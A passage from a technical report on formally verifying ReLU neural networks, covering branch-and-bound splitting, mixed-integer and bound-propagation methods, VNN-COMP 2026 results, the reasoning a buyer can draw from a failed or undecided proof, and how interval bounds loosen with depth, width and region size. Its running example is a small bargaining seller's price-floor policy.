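Halving the range of every input once gives four parts for the seller, 32 for a network with five inputs, and about a million for one with twenty. The number of cases in neuron splitting depends instead on the number of unstable neurons, with up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns for k of them. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs and many unstable neurons better, while neuron splitting is better for networks with many inputs or few unstable neurons. Li, Song and Li (2026) make the same division in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, where they consider input splitting effective for low-dimensional problems such as aircraft collision avoidance, but intractable for images.

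Splitting on an input also tightens the bounds on many neurons at once. Each part is a smaller box, so any bounding method applies to it unchanged. Splitting on a neuron can leave a part of the box with slanted edges, which CROWN doesn't take into account.

Chang's single-issue bargaining network had two inputs, so input splitting would be the natural choice. Neuron splitting could also work on such a network, because most on-off patterns never occur. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line, and 64 lines divide the input box into at most 2,081 pieces, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ possible patterns for 64 neurons. A policy whose input encodes the state of the negotiation as a long string of bits has too many inputs for repeated halving and would probably need neuron splitting.

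*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a single search to cover a controller network and the system it controls over several time steps. The search can split the controller's neurons or the range of the system's state at any step. This could help verify a seller whose inputs include its own previous ask, because a plain input box would include histories that the network never produces. The verifier would need a model of the bids a buyer might make in reply.

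### Mixed-integer programs and Sherlock

In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) defined range estimation with an explicit tolerance δ > 0. Given a network and an input region with flat sides, the task is to find an interval that contains every output and extends past the true minimum and maximum by at most δ. For the seller with δ = 0.001, the lower end must be between 49.999 and 50.

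Their program, Sherlock, relies on mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The restriction makes it possible to describe a ReLU exactly. Each unstable neuron gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1. With l and u as the limits on the neuron's input z, the constraints on its output h are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, and z can't be negative. If s = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and z can't be positive. Minimising the ask under these constraints gives the true minimum.

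Letting each switch s take any value between 0 and 1 turns the encoding back into the triangle relaxation. The linear program's solution for the seller has an ask of 40 and both switches at 0.75. A solver typically deals with such fractions by branch and bound. It divides the problem into two parts with a neuron split, setting a switch to 0 in one part and 1 in the other.

The version above, with separate limits for each neuron, comes from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). Dutta and colleagues used one large constant M in place of u and −l. The result is unsound if M is so small that the constraints exclude real situations, and the relaxation is very loose if M is too large. With M = 100, the seller's relaxed minimum would be −1,940, and the solver would have to tighten this bound entirely by branching. Dutta and colleagues suggested estimating M from the weights and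 the input region.

They found that solving one mixed-integer program for the whole range could be expensive, so Sherlock alternates between two kinds of search. To find the lower end of the range, it does the following:

1. From a starting situation, move downhill until the ask stops falling. Each move solves a linear program over the inputs that share the current on-off pattern.
2. Ask a mixed-integer solver whether any situation in the region gives an ask at least δ lower.
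3. If one exists, return to step 1 from there. If none exists, return the current ask minus δ as the floor.

Suppose Sherlock starts on the seller's network at t = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The ask is 70 throughout that triangle, so the downhill search can make no progress. The solver then finds a situation with an ask of 69.999 or less, which must be in one of the other three triangles. From there the downhill search reaches 50. The solver finds no situation with an ask of 49.999 or less, so Sherlock returns 49.999.

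The procedure must end because every round lowers the ask by at least δ, and the ask can't fall below the true minimum. For the seller, this means at most 20,000 rounds. On the randomly generated networks that Sherlock solved, the average number of rounds was between 2 and 24, depending on the type of network.

Sherlock solved far fewer networks when the neurons were more densely connected. Dutta and colleagues generated networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, and allowed 20 minutes for each. Sherlock solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the weights were nonzero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were. Trained networks with few inputs were easier, and one with two inputs and 1,500 neurons took just under ten minutes.

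The comparison program, Reluplex, could only check whether an output could cross a given threshold, so Dutta and colleagues used bisection to find ranges with it. For the seller, bisection would start between the interval bound of 30 and the observed ask of 50. Narrowing that gap to 0.01 would take 11 checks, each a separate proof or refutation.

### The worst case and ACAS Xu

One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one can be very hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for every such problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks.

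The result concerns the worst case, and a particular bargaining policy may be much easier to verify. Zhou and colleagues point out that the maximum number of patterns halves with each additional neuron that better bounds show to be stable. If bound propagation showed that 100 of the 128 hidden neurons in a freight haulier's policy were stable, the maximum would fall from a 39-digit number to about 268 million. The search may need to examine only a small fraction of those.

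Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron only occasionally. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

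The best-known threshold claim about a policy network is probably property 1 of ACAS Xu, which is that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property applies when the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Both angles can take any value, so the claim covers a large region, unlike most verification problems, which cover small changes to single images. The claim that a buyer never offers more than a ceiling has the same form.

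### Including the splits in the bound

CROWN computes its bound over the whole box even when a neuron split has excluded part of it. This did no harm in the seller's tree, but it can do so in other networks. In the altered network from the discussion of slopes, the second neuron raises the ask, so the price is 70 − 20·h1 + 20·h2. With a well-chosen slope, CROWN gives the exact minimum of 50 without any splitting. If the verifier then splits on z2, the neuron returns z2 itself in the part z2 ≥ 0, and CROWN's formula becomes

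f ≥ 70 + 10t − 30b.

Its lowest value is 40, at t = 0 and b = 1, so the split has made the bound worse. That point has z2 = −1, so it isn't in this part.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects this by subtracting a multiple of z2 from the formula:

f ≥ 70 + 10t − 30b − β(t − b), for any β ≥ 0.

The subtraction is valid because t − b is never negative in this part, so it can only lower the formula's value. Outside the part, it can raise the value, which removes the false minimum. With β = 10, the formula is 70 − 20b, and its lowest value is 50.

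The verifier uses one multiplier β for each split neuron and optimises these multipliers together with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β and fixed neuron limits, the result equals that of a linear program that includes the split constraints.

The multipliers also reveal parts that contain no situations. An earlier variant of the seller had a third neuron with input z3 = t + b − 1.99. The part where z1 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0 is empty, because t + b can't be both at most 1 and at least 1.99. With the same multiplier for both splits, the correction to the floor is

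β·z1 − β·z3 = 0.99β,

which grows without limit as β increases. The verifier can therefore discard the part. Without such a check, it could go on splitting an empty part, and a search based on CROWN alone would not be complete.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 claims about a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per claim. The figures for the other two verifiers come from their own authors, so hardware differences account for some of the gap.

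| Method of bounding the parts | Average time | Average number of branches | Claims unsettled after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN explored about 200 times as many branches as the linear programs in a twentieth of the time. A graphics processor can bound many parts at once, and this more than made up for the larger number of branches.

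Even an unfinished search gives a valid floor, the lowest of the current leaf bounds. On an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, Wang and colleagues certified 69.9% of images this way, compared with 51.0% for the multi-neuron method PRIMA and 16.0% for CROWN alone. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 84.2%. For such small networks, they spent 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened the neurons' limits before the search began. This might also work well for a freight haulier's policy, which is even smaller.

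### Clipping the region

A lower bound that is too low to prove the threshold for a whole box may still prove it for some of the box. CROWN's formula for the seller's whole box is 60 − 20t, which is at least 45 whenever t ≤ 0.75, so the first calculation proves the threshold of 45 for the first three quarters of the negotiation. Only the box with t from 0.75 to 1 remains, and its bound is 46. The proof therefore takes two bound calculations, compared with five for the input-splitting tree.

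Clip-and-Verify automates this step. After each split, it removes the slices of the new boxes that the parent's formula has already proved. It can also use neuron splits to shrink the box, or tighten the limits of individual neurons directly from the constraints. Zhou and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines the methods described above.

The full version reduced the number of parts from 7.15 million to 1.53 million on the ACAS Xu problems, and by 96% on a set of control problems called lsnc. The lighter version, which only shrinks boxes, was slightly faster on ACAS Xu even though it examined twice as many parts. On a benchmark from computer systems, it took less than half as long as the full version. Tightening individual neurons takes time, and on easier problems it may not save enough splits to be worthwhile.

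Clipping made the clearest difference on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller for a simulated drone was stable over a large set of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in three days. The lighter version of clipping took 58 hours, and the full version took 22 hours, with more than a billion parts. On a larger set of states, only the full version finished.

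### Choosing the next split

A poor choice of split near the root adds a lot of computation, because the search repeats the wasted work in every branch below it. For neuron splits, a common rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, tries each one, and keeps the split that improves the bound most.

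Li and colleagues' rule starts from the situation where the bound is lowest. For the seller's whole box, that is t = 1 and b = 0, where the first neuron's upper line causes the whole error, so the rule splits on z1. In the part where z1 ≥ 0, the lowest point moves to t = 1 and b = 1, where the error comes from the second neuron. The rule therefore produces the three-leaf tree above.

Li and colleagues' rule ignores errors from lower lines, because α-CROWN can already reduce them by changing the slope. The rule cut the average number of branches from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8 on one set of image classification problems, but raised it from 33,533 to 52,884 on a wider network, because a few problems became much harder. FSB had the lowest average number of branches on all four of their benchmarks, and the lowest average time on three. The rule looks like a good alternative to BaBSR, but the evidence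 that it improves on FSB is weak.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, instead spent more time on each choice. Near the top of the tree, their method tries two levels of splits for each candidate before choosing one. In the verifier Marabou, this raised the number of problems solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, but changing the depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the 47 to 36. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved problems that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average, but solved only two more in total. Lookahead can also slow down easy problems. One took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

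In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how the search moves down the tree, but not how it chooses which neuron to split. An ordinary search computes a bound after every split, although most of the early bounds on a long path are too low to prove anything. Their program, BMiner, makes several splits before computing each bound, increasing the number each time, until the bound is high enough for a proof. It then searches backwards for the earliest point on the path where the proof succeeds. This works because a further split rarely lowers the bound. On 500 image problems, BMiner reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%. It would help little with a small bargaining policy if, like the seller's network, the policy needs only two splits.

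## False alarms

A verifier can return three verdicts on the claim that a policy never offers below c. "Proved" means that the certified lower bound on the offer is at least c. "Refuted" means that the verifier has found a concrete situation in which the network offers less than c. "Undecided" means that it has neither such a bound nor a counterexample. A false alarm is an undecided verdict on a true claim, which happens when the certified bound is too loose to prove it.

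### Why a low bound doesn't refute a claim

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the term "false alarm" for a verifier's report of a nonexistent violation, caused by a bound that is too low. To avoid false alarms, the verifier in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) checks whether a failed bound comes with a valid counterexample. If it does, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem.

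CROWN's formula for the two-neuron seller is lowest at the deadline, so that is the natural place to look for a violation. The network's asking price there is 50. If the threshold is 55, this price violates it and the claim is false. If the threshold is 45, CROWN's bound of 40 is still too low to prove the claim, but the price at the deadline doesn't violate the threshold.

Ren and colleagues describe the state of a proof with a signed score, which for a price floor is the certified bound minus the threshold. With m as the true minimum and L as the certified bound,

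L − c = (m − c) − (m − L).

The score is the margin between the true minimum and the threshold, minus the looseness of the bound. For a threshold of 45, CROWN's score is 5 − 10 = −5. A negative score normally leads to another split. In Ren and colleagues' basic algorithm, it refutes the claim only when no neurons are left to split.

A search that times out might have proved or disproved the claim with another minute, whereas CROWN finishes on the seller's network and returns 40 every time, so running it for longer wouldn't help. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows how differently verifiers can fail to reach a verdict. It tested general software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. One verifier, 2LS, returned "unknown" 894 times. Another, ESBMC, never returned "unknown", but it timed out 539 times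 and ran out of memory 211 times.

About 3% of all verdicts in those tests were wrong. A wrong "proved" is worse than a false alarm, because the owner relies on a floor that doesn't exist. A wrong "refuted" is easier to catch, since anyone with the network can run it on the supposed counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2026, the annual verification contest, a late bug in a tool called Agate made its counterexamples invalid and contributed to its 955 penalties.

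Some tools also return "proved" without a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for the lowest and highest outputs, and accepts a claim if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu networks, it accepted 115 of the 139 true claims and made no errors, but these results still came from testing and don't prove the claims.

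### The margin decides which method is enough

The table shows the verdicts on four thresholds for the seller. The interval bound is 30, CROWN's bound is 40, and branch and bound finds the true minimum of 50.

| Threshold | Margin | Intervals | CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | proved | proved | proved |
| 35 | 15 | undecided | proved | proved |
| 45 | 5 | undecided | undecided | proved |
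| 55 | −5 | undecided | undecided | refuted |

Interval bounds raise false alarms at thresholds of 35 and 45, and CROWN raises one at 45. The undecided verdicts at 55 aren't false alarms, because the claim is false there. Neither bound can show that it is false, but any situation at t = 1 is a counterexample.

A method proves a threshold exactly when its looseness is no greater than the margin. For this network, interval bounds are 20 too low and CROWN bounds are 10 too low, so they need margins of at least 20 and 10 respectively. The seller could prove a threshold of 35 with a single CROWN calculation, but that would still allow sales at a loss because its reservation value is 45. Proving the useful threshold of 45 requires splitting because the margin is only 5.

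The owner doesn't know the margin in advance because the true minimum is unknown, but running the network on a few situations gives an upper limit on the margin. If one of the asks is 50, the margin for a threshold of 45 is at most 5. If quickly computed bounds on similar networks are usually loose by more than 5, it makes sense to start with branch and bound.

### How often cheap bounds fail

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 claims, each with its own time limit. Thirteen tools competed on rented computers of equal cost, and the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. For most claims, nobody knows in advance whether the claim is true, so a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network, with a small allowance for rounding in the output.

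One entrant, SuperSimple, uses only methods that need little computation. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN. If all three fail, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into smaller ones. Ladner and colleagues present it as a guide to what people can achieve without specialist knowledge or large computers.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182. SuperSimple proved 544 and refuted 1,007, which is 27% as many proofs but 85% as many refutations. This difference is expected, because refuting a claim takes only a counterexample, which needs no bound.

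The 27% figure understates SuperSimple's relative performance, partly because SuperSimple has no results on eight of the benchmarks. In two others, both about image classifiers, the proposers had removed the claims that CROWN could prove by itself. On the remaining 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 544 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 1,341, which raises the share to 41%. Splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also uses tighter relaxations and mixed-integer programs, and it ran on a graphics processor while SuperSimple did not.

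Results differ widely between the benchmarks behind the average. The table shows six benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN proved or disproved every claim, so its results show which claims were true.

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Inputs | True claims | Proved by SuperSimple | False claims | Refuted by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 54 | 47 | 38 |
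| Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 59 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 30 | 418 | 161 | 662 | 662 |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming tasks | 1 to 308 | 194 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Malbeware | Classifying malware | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 29 | 29 |

Bounds that take little compute can be insufficient even when a network has few inputs. SuperSimple did best on the benchmark with the most inputs and worst on Cersyve, where each claim covers every state that the controlled system can be in. A claim about every situation in a negotiation is similarly broad.

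The safeNLP networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, are closest in size to the freight hauliers' policies. SuperSimple proved 39% of the true claims about the safeNLP networks.

Property 1 in the ACAS Xu benchmark, the claim that resembles a buyer's price ceiling, holds for all 45 networks. SuperSimple proved it for none of them, although it proved 54 of the other 94 true claims. Its successful proofs on this benchmark took less than ten seconds out of the 116 allowed, so the failures were probably due to loose bounds and not timeouts. Property 1 was not hard to prove with splitting, since Vibecheck, the tool that came second, took less than six seconds for each network.

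The claims in TLLVerifyBench are the most similar to the seller's. Its networks have two inputs and one output, and each claim compares the output with a random threshold over a fixed square. α,β-CROWN settled all 32 claims, but SuperSimple has no results on this benchmark or seven others. None of the benchmarks involves bargaining, and some proposers deliberately chose hard claims, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often bounds that take little compute would fail on a bargaining policy.

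### What an observer can infer from a failed proof

Suppose a buyer learns that a seller tried and failed to prove a floor of 45. Suppose also that 80% of sellers' networks respect that floor, and that the method proves the claim for 60% of those (both percentages are invented). The method is sound, so it never proves a false claim.

Out of 100 networks, 80 respect the threshold. The method proves this for 48 of them and fails on the other 32. It also fails on all 20 networks that don't respect the threshold. So when the method fails, the probability that the network respects the threshold is 32/52, or about 62%.

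This probability depends heavily on how good the method is.

| Share of true claims the method proves | Probability that the claim is true after a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 99% | 4% |

The failure of a weak method should hardly change the buyer's mind, while the failure of a very strong one makes a violation likely.

So far, the buyer knows only that there is no proof. Now suppose the seller's tool also searches for violations and finds and reports one in 90% of the networks that have any. Of the 20 networks that break the threshold, it refutes 18 and leaves 2 undecided. If the buyer learns that the verdict was "undecided", the claim has a 32/34 probability of being true, or about 94%, which is higher than the 80% the buyer started with even though the proof failed.

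In general, let p be the initial probability that the claim is true, s the share of true claims that the tool proves, and a the share of false claims that it refutes. After an undecided verdict, the probability is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

An undecided verdict makes the claim more likely to be true if a is greater than s, and less likely if a is smaller. For SuperSimple, a was usually greater. On the six benchmarks in the table above, 562 of the 571 claims it left undecided were true. But on the contest's soundness benchmark, which hides violations from searches of this kind, at least 45 of the 49 claims it left undecided were false. An undecided verdict is therefore reassuring only if the search would probably have found a violation if one existed, which is doubtful if someone has trained the network to hide one.

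### When the owner chooses what to show

These calculations assume that the buyer sees the result of a fixed procedure, but an owner who runs the verifier in private can choose which results to reveal. In the search example, an owner who finds a violation could report "undecided" instead. The 18 refuted networks would then look the same as the undecided ones, and the probability would fall from 94% back to 62%. A buyer who has the network's weights can avoid this by running the search themselves.

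The owner can also choose how much effort to put into finding a proof. Suppose a stronger method would prove 99% of the true claims. If every owner tried it and showed any proof it produced, the buyer could infer from a missing proof that the stronger method had failed, and the probability that the claim was still true would be 4%. If half of the owners stopped after the weaker method, whatever its result, that probability would be 45%. The buyer's conclusion therefore depends on why an owner might have stopped early.

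Cost is a poor excuse for not verifying a small policy, because α,β-CROWN is publicly available and strong verifiers have become easier to build. Vibecheck's developers made it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The owner of a large network could more plausibly have run out of time or money. Some owners may also prefer not to publish a floor at all.

An owner could even make a network harder to verify without changing its offers. A program called ReluSplitter, which supplied one of the contest's benchmarks, rewrites networks in this way by making stable neurons unstable. The seller's network shows how little it can take. Add two neurons that cancel each other out:

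f(t, b) + 40·max(0, b − 0.5) − 40·max(0, b − 0.5).

Every ask stays the same, but a relaxation that treats each neuron separately uses a lower line for the first new neuron and an upper line for the second, and these lines don't cancel. CROWN's bound falls from 40 to 20, and α-CROWN gets 30 with the best choice of slopes, so neither method can still prove the threshold of 35. Splitting the range of b at 0.5 makes both new neurons stable and removes the extra error. A buyer who can see the weights would notice such an obvious pair, but a subtler rewrite could be hard to distinguish from the irregularities that ordinary training produces.

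Selection matters less when the owner shows a successful proof. A sound proof is no weaker because the owner tried nine other methods that failed, whereas running ten statistical tests and reporting only the one that succeeded makes a chance result more likely. Selection is still risky if the verifiers are faulty. If each of thirteen verifiers had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a particular false claim as proved, an owner who tried them all would have a 12% chance of getting at least one such report.

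The owner also chooses the input region. An earlier variant of the seller had a third neuron that lowered the ask to 30 when t and b were both 1. For t between 0 and 0.99, that neuron always returns zero, so a floor of 50 is true and easy to prove. An owner could present this proof accurately, and a buyer who overlooked the limit on t would not know that the price can fall to 30 in the last hundredth of the negotiation.

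## How bounds loosen with depth, width and the size of the input region

A false alarm occurs when the looseness of a bound exceeds the margin between the policy's lowest possible offer and the threshold. Interval bounds loosen as a network gets deeper and wider. Linear relaxation loses accuracy only at unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input can be either positive or negative over the input region. A larger region makes more neurons unstable.

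### Twelve layers that change nothing

Take a layer that turns two numbers x and y into

(x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2.

A layer that maps x and y to (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 gives back x and y when applied twice, so a stack of 12 such layers has no effect. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, each output of the first layer lies between −√2 and √2. These intervals are correct individually, but together they allow pairs that the layer never produces, such as (√2, √2). Calculating the second layer's bounds from them therefore widens the intervals by another factor of √2, although the true range returns to between −1 and 1. After 12 layers, the computed range is (√2)¹² = 64 times too wide.

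Each layer turns a square into a diamond, and interval propagation then encloses the diamond in a larger square. This is called the wrapping effect.

The first layer of the two-neuron seller is the same map, multiplied by √2 and shifted. Suppose we put extra layers in front of the seller's network that apply this map to t − 0.5 and b − 0.5. Adding a large constant to each neuron and subtracting it in the next layer keeps the extra ReLUs active. With an even number of extra layers, every ask stays the same, but some certified bounds change.

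| Extra layers | Intervals | CROWN with interval limits | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | −90 | −20 | 40 |
| 12 | −2,490 | −1,220 | 40 |

CROWN multiplies the layers together as it works backwards, so the extra layers cancel out. Its remaining error of 10 comes from the seller's two unstable neurons, not from depth. The third column shows CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation. It takes each neuron's limits from interval propagation, so part of the wrapping effect remains.

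Making up for 12 extra layers by splitting the inputs would take much more computation. Interval propagation would need boxes 64 times narrower in both t and b, and so 4,096 times as many boxes.

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, analysed the same effect for orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths as rotations and reflections do. A random orthogonal map on n numbers widens intervals by a factor of about √(2n/π). Composing several such maps gives another orthogonal map, so the true range widens by this factor only once, while interval propagation applies it at every layer. With 64 neurons per layer, the factor is about 6.4, and after five layers the intervals are roughly 1,700 times too wide.

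The theorem covers only linear layers, but Krukowski and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers. Intervals often showed only that a class probability lay between 0 and 1. Affine arithmetic, which carries linear formulas through the layers much as CROWN does, gave ranges close to those found by sampling 1,000 inputs.

### Tightness at the start of training

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the layer-wise box. The optimal box is the smallest one that contains every output, and the layer-wise box is the one that interval propagation returns. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means they are useless. The 12-layer stack has a tightness of 1/64, or about 0.016. The seller's asks run from 50 to 70 and the intervals give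 30 to 70, so the tightness there is 0.5.

For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and inputs that can each move by ε, the two boxes have these radii:

optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε

layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε

The bars remove minus signs, as they did in the interval calculation. The layer-wise formula removes them before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms can't cancel as they can in the optimal formula, which multiplies first.

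In a two-layer linear network, the boxes agree for every input region only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The seller's network meets this condition for elapsed time, which lowers the ask through both neurons as it increases, but not for the bid, which lowers the ask through one neuron and raises it through the other. Tightness would be 0.5 even without the ReLUs.

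Training starts from random weights, about half of which are negative. When d random terms with mixed signs are added, cancellation keeps the total in proportion to √d, whereas without the signs it grows in proportion to d. Tightness should therefore fall as 1/√d. For two linear layers with normally distributed weights and d hidden neurons between them, Mao and colleagues proved the exact formula

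tightness = √π·Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here tightness is the ratio of the two average widths. It is 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. Starting with smaller weights doesn't help, because it shrinks both boxes equally.

For a linear network with L layers, where L is greater than two, tightness is at most t^⌊L/2⌋, where t is the tightness of a two-layer network whose hidden layer is as wide as the deeper network's narrowest hidden layer. This upper limit therefore falls exponentially with depth.

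| Weight layers | Limit at width 2 | Limit at width 64 | Limit at width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.024 | 0.0031 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |

Mao and colleagues have since formalised all their proofs in Lean. The depth result covers only linear networks with random weights. For two-layer ReLU networks with a wide hidden layer, they proved that tightness is about √2 times the linear value, as one would expect if half of the neurons are off. For deeper ReLU networks they relied on measurements. In an untrained image classifier, tightness again fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

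These measurements use local tightness, the ratio for a vanishingly small region around one input, where no neuron switches on or off. For the seller, local tightness is 1 where only one neuron is on and 0.5 where both are. In tests on a small trained network, the local value was within about 0.5% of the exact value for pixel changes up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1. A claim about a whole negotiation covers a much larger region, so local tightness is only a rough guide there.

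### What interval training costs

Interval training adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss that interval bounds allow in a region around each training example. Mao and colleagues proved that this raises tightness in a linear network under certain conditions. Adversarial training searches each region for an input with high loss and trains the network on it, without computing any bounds.

The table compares training methods for a four-layer network that classifies small colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no such change alters the classification. IBP-R adds a weak interval term to adversarial training, and SABR applies intervals to only a small part of each region. The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from earlier work.

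| Training | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Interval | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than adversarial training did, but its accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. The extra tightness wasn't needed for these small regions, where IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033. Loose intervals don't prevent certification when the verifier uses a stronger method, such as branch and bound. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, SABR overtook IBP-R. It certified 31.2% of images with a tightness of 0.950, while IBP-R certified 27.9% with a tightness of 0.124. Tight intervals may therefore be more useful for a price floor, which covers a large region.

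Mao and colleagues also applied interval training to networks with 3 to 13 layers. The share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell, although they had expected deeper networks to fit the data better. Tightness fell up to 7 layers and then rose, which suggests that training kept the bounds of the deepest networks tight at the expense of some fit. Widening a 7-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept improving the result, but by less each time. For interval training, it therefore seems better to add neurons to a few layers than to add layers.

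How much this condition restricts a bargaining policy depends on what the policy has to do. If all paths from a given input to the price have the same sign, the price can move in only one direction as that input rises. A seller whose ask falls steadily over time and rises steadily with the bid could meet this condition without any loss. The two-neuron seller couldn't, because at half time it asks more when the bid is middling than when it is low or high.

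### Claims that intervals can't prove

At half time, the seller's ask is 70 − 20·|b − 0.5|, so it is at least 65 for bids from 0.25 to 0.75. Interval propagation proves this only for bids from 0.375 to 0.625. Over the wider range, its bounds include the case where both hidden neurons equal 0.25 at once, which gives a lower bound of 60.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that redesigning the network can't always solve this problem. They considered points spaced two units apart on a line, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. For any ReLU network that classifies three such points correctly, there is a valid claim about the regions around them that interval analysis can't prove. Similarly, the seller's ask at half time goes from below 65 to above it and back as the bid rises.

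The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. If the region around each point has radius α, which is at most 1, interval analysis can't prove that such a network classifies 2/α + 5 or more points correctly (rounding 2/α up). With α = 0.5, it fails for nine points. A network with one hidden layer can classify all of these regions correctly, so the limit comes from the proof method.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds accurate to within δ. It also gives an example of two networks that compute the same function, where intervals prove an upper limit for one but not the other.

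The two results are compatible because the approximation leaves a small error, so a true claim with a margin smaller than that error may remain unproved. A seller whose offers always stay above its threshold by some margin could therefore, in principle, replace its network with one that makes nearly the same offers and whose floor can be proved with intervals. Finding that replacement may be difficult, since Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into a form suitable for interval analysis is NP-hard.

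### The size of the input region

At t = 0.65 and b = 0.45, both of the seller's neurons are on and the ask is 64. The table shows what happens as the region around this point grows.

| How far t and b may move | Unstable neurons | True minimum | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 56 | 53 | 48 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 50 | 44 | 36 |
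| Whole box | 2 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

CROWN is exact while both neurons are stable. Its error then grows to 1, 3, 6 and finally 10. The error keeps growing after both neurons become unstable because wider limits move the upper lines further from the ReLUs. Interval bounds have an error even in the smallest region, where their tightness is 0.5.

Larger networks behave similarly. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports that the number of unstable neurons rose with the permitted change, on both photographs and an artificial data set. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes the increase as stepwise, since each neuron becomes unstable at a particular region size. The number rises quickly in large networks.

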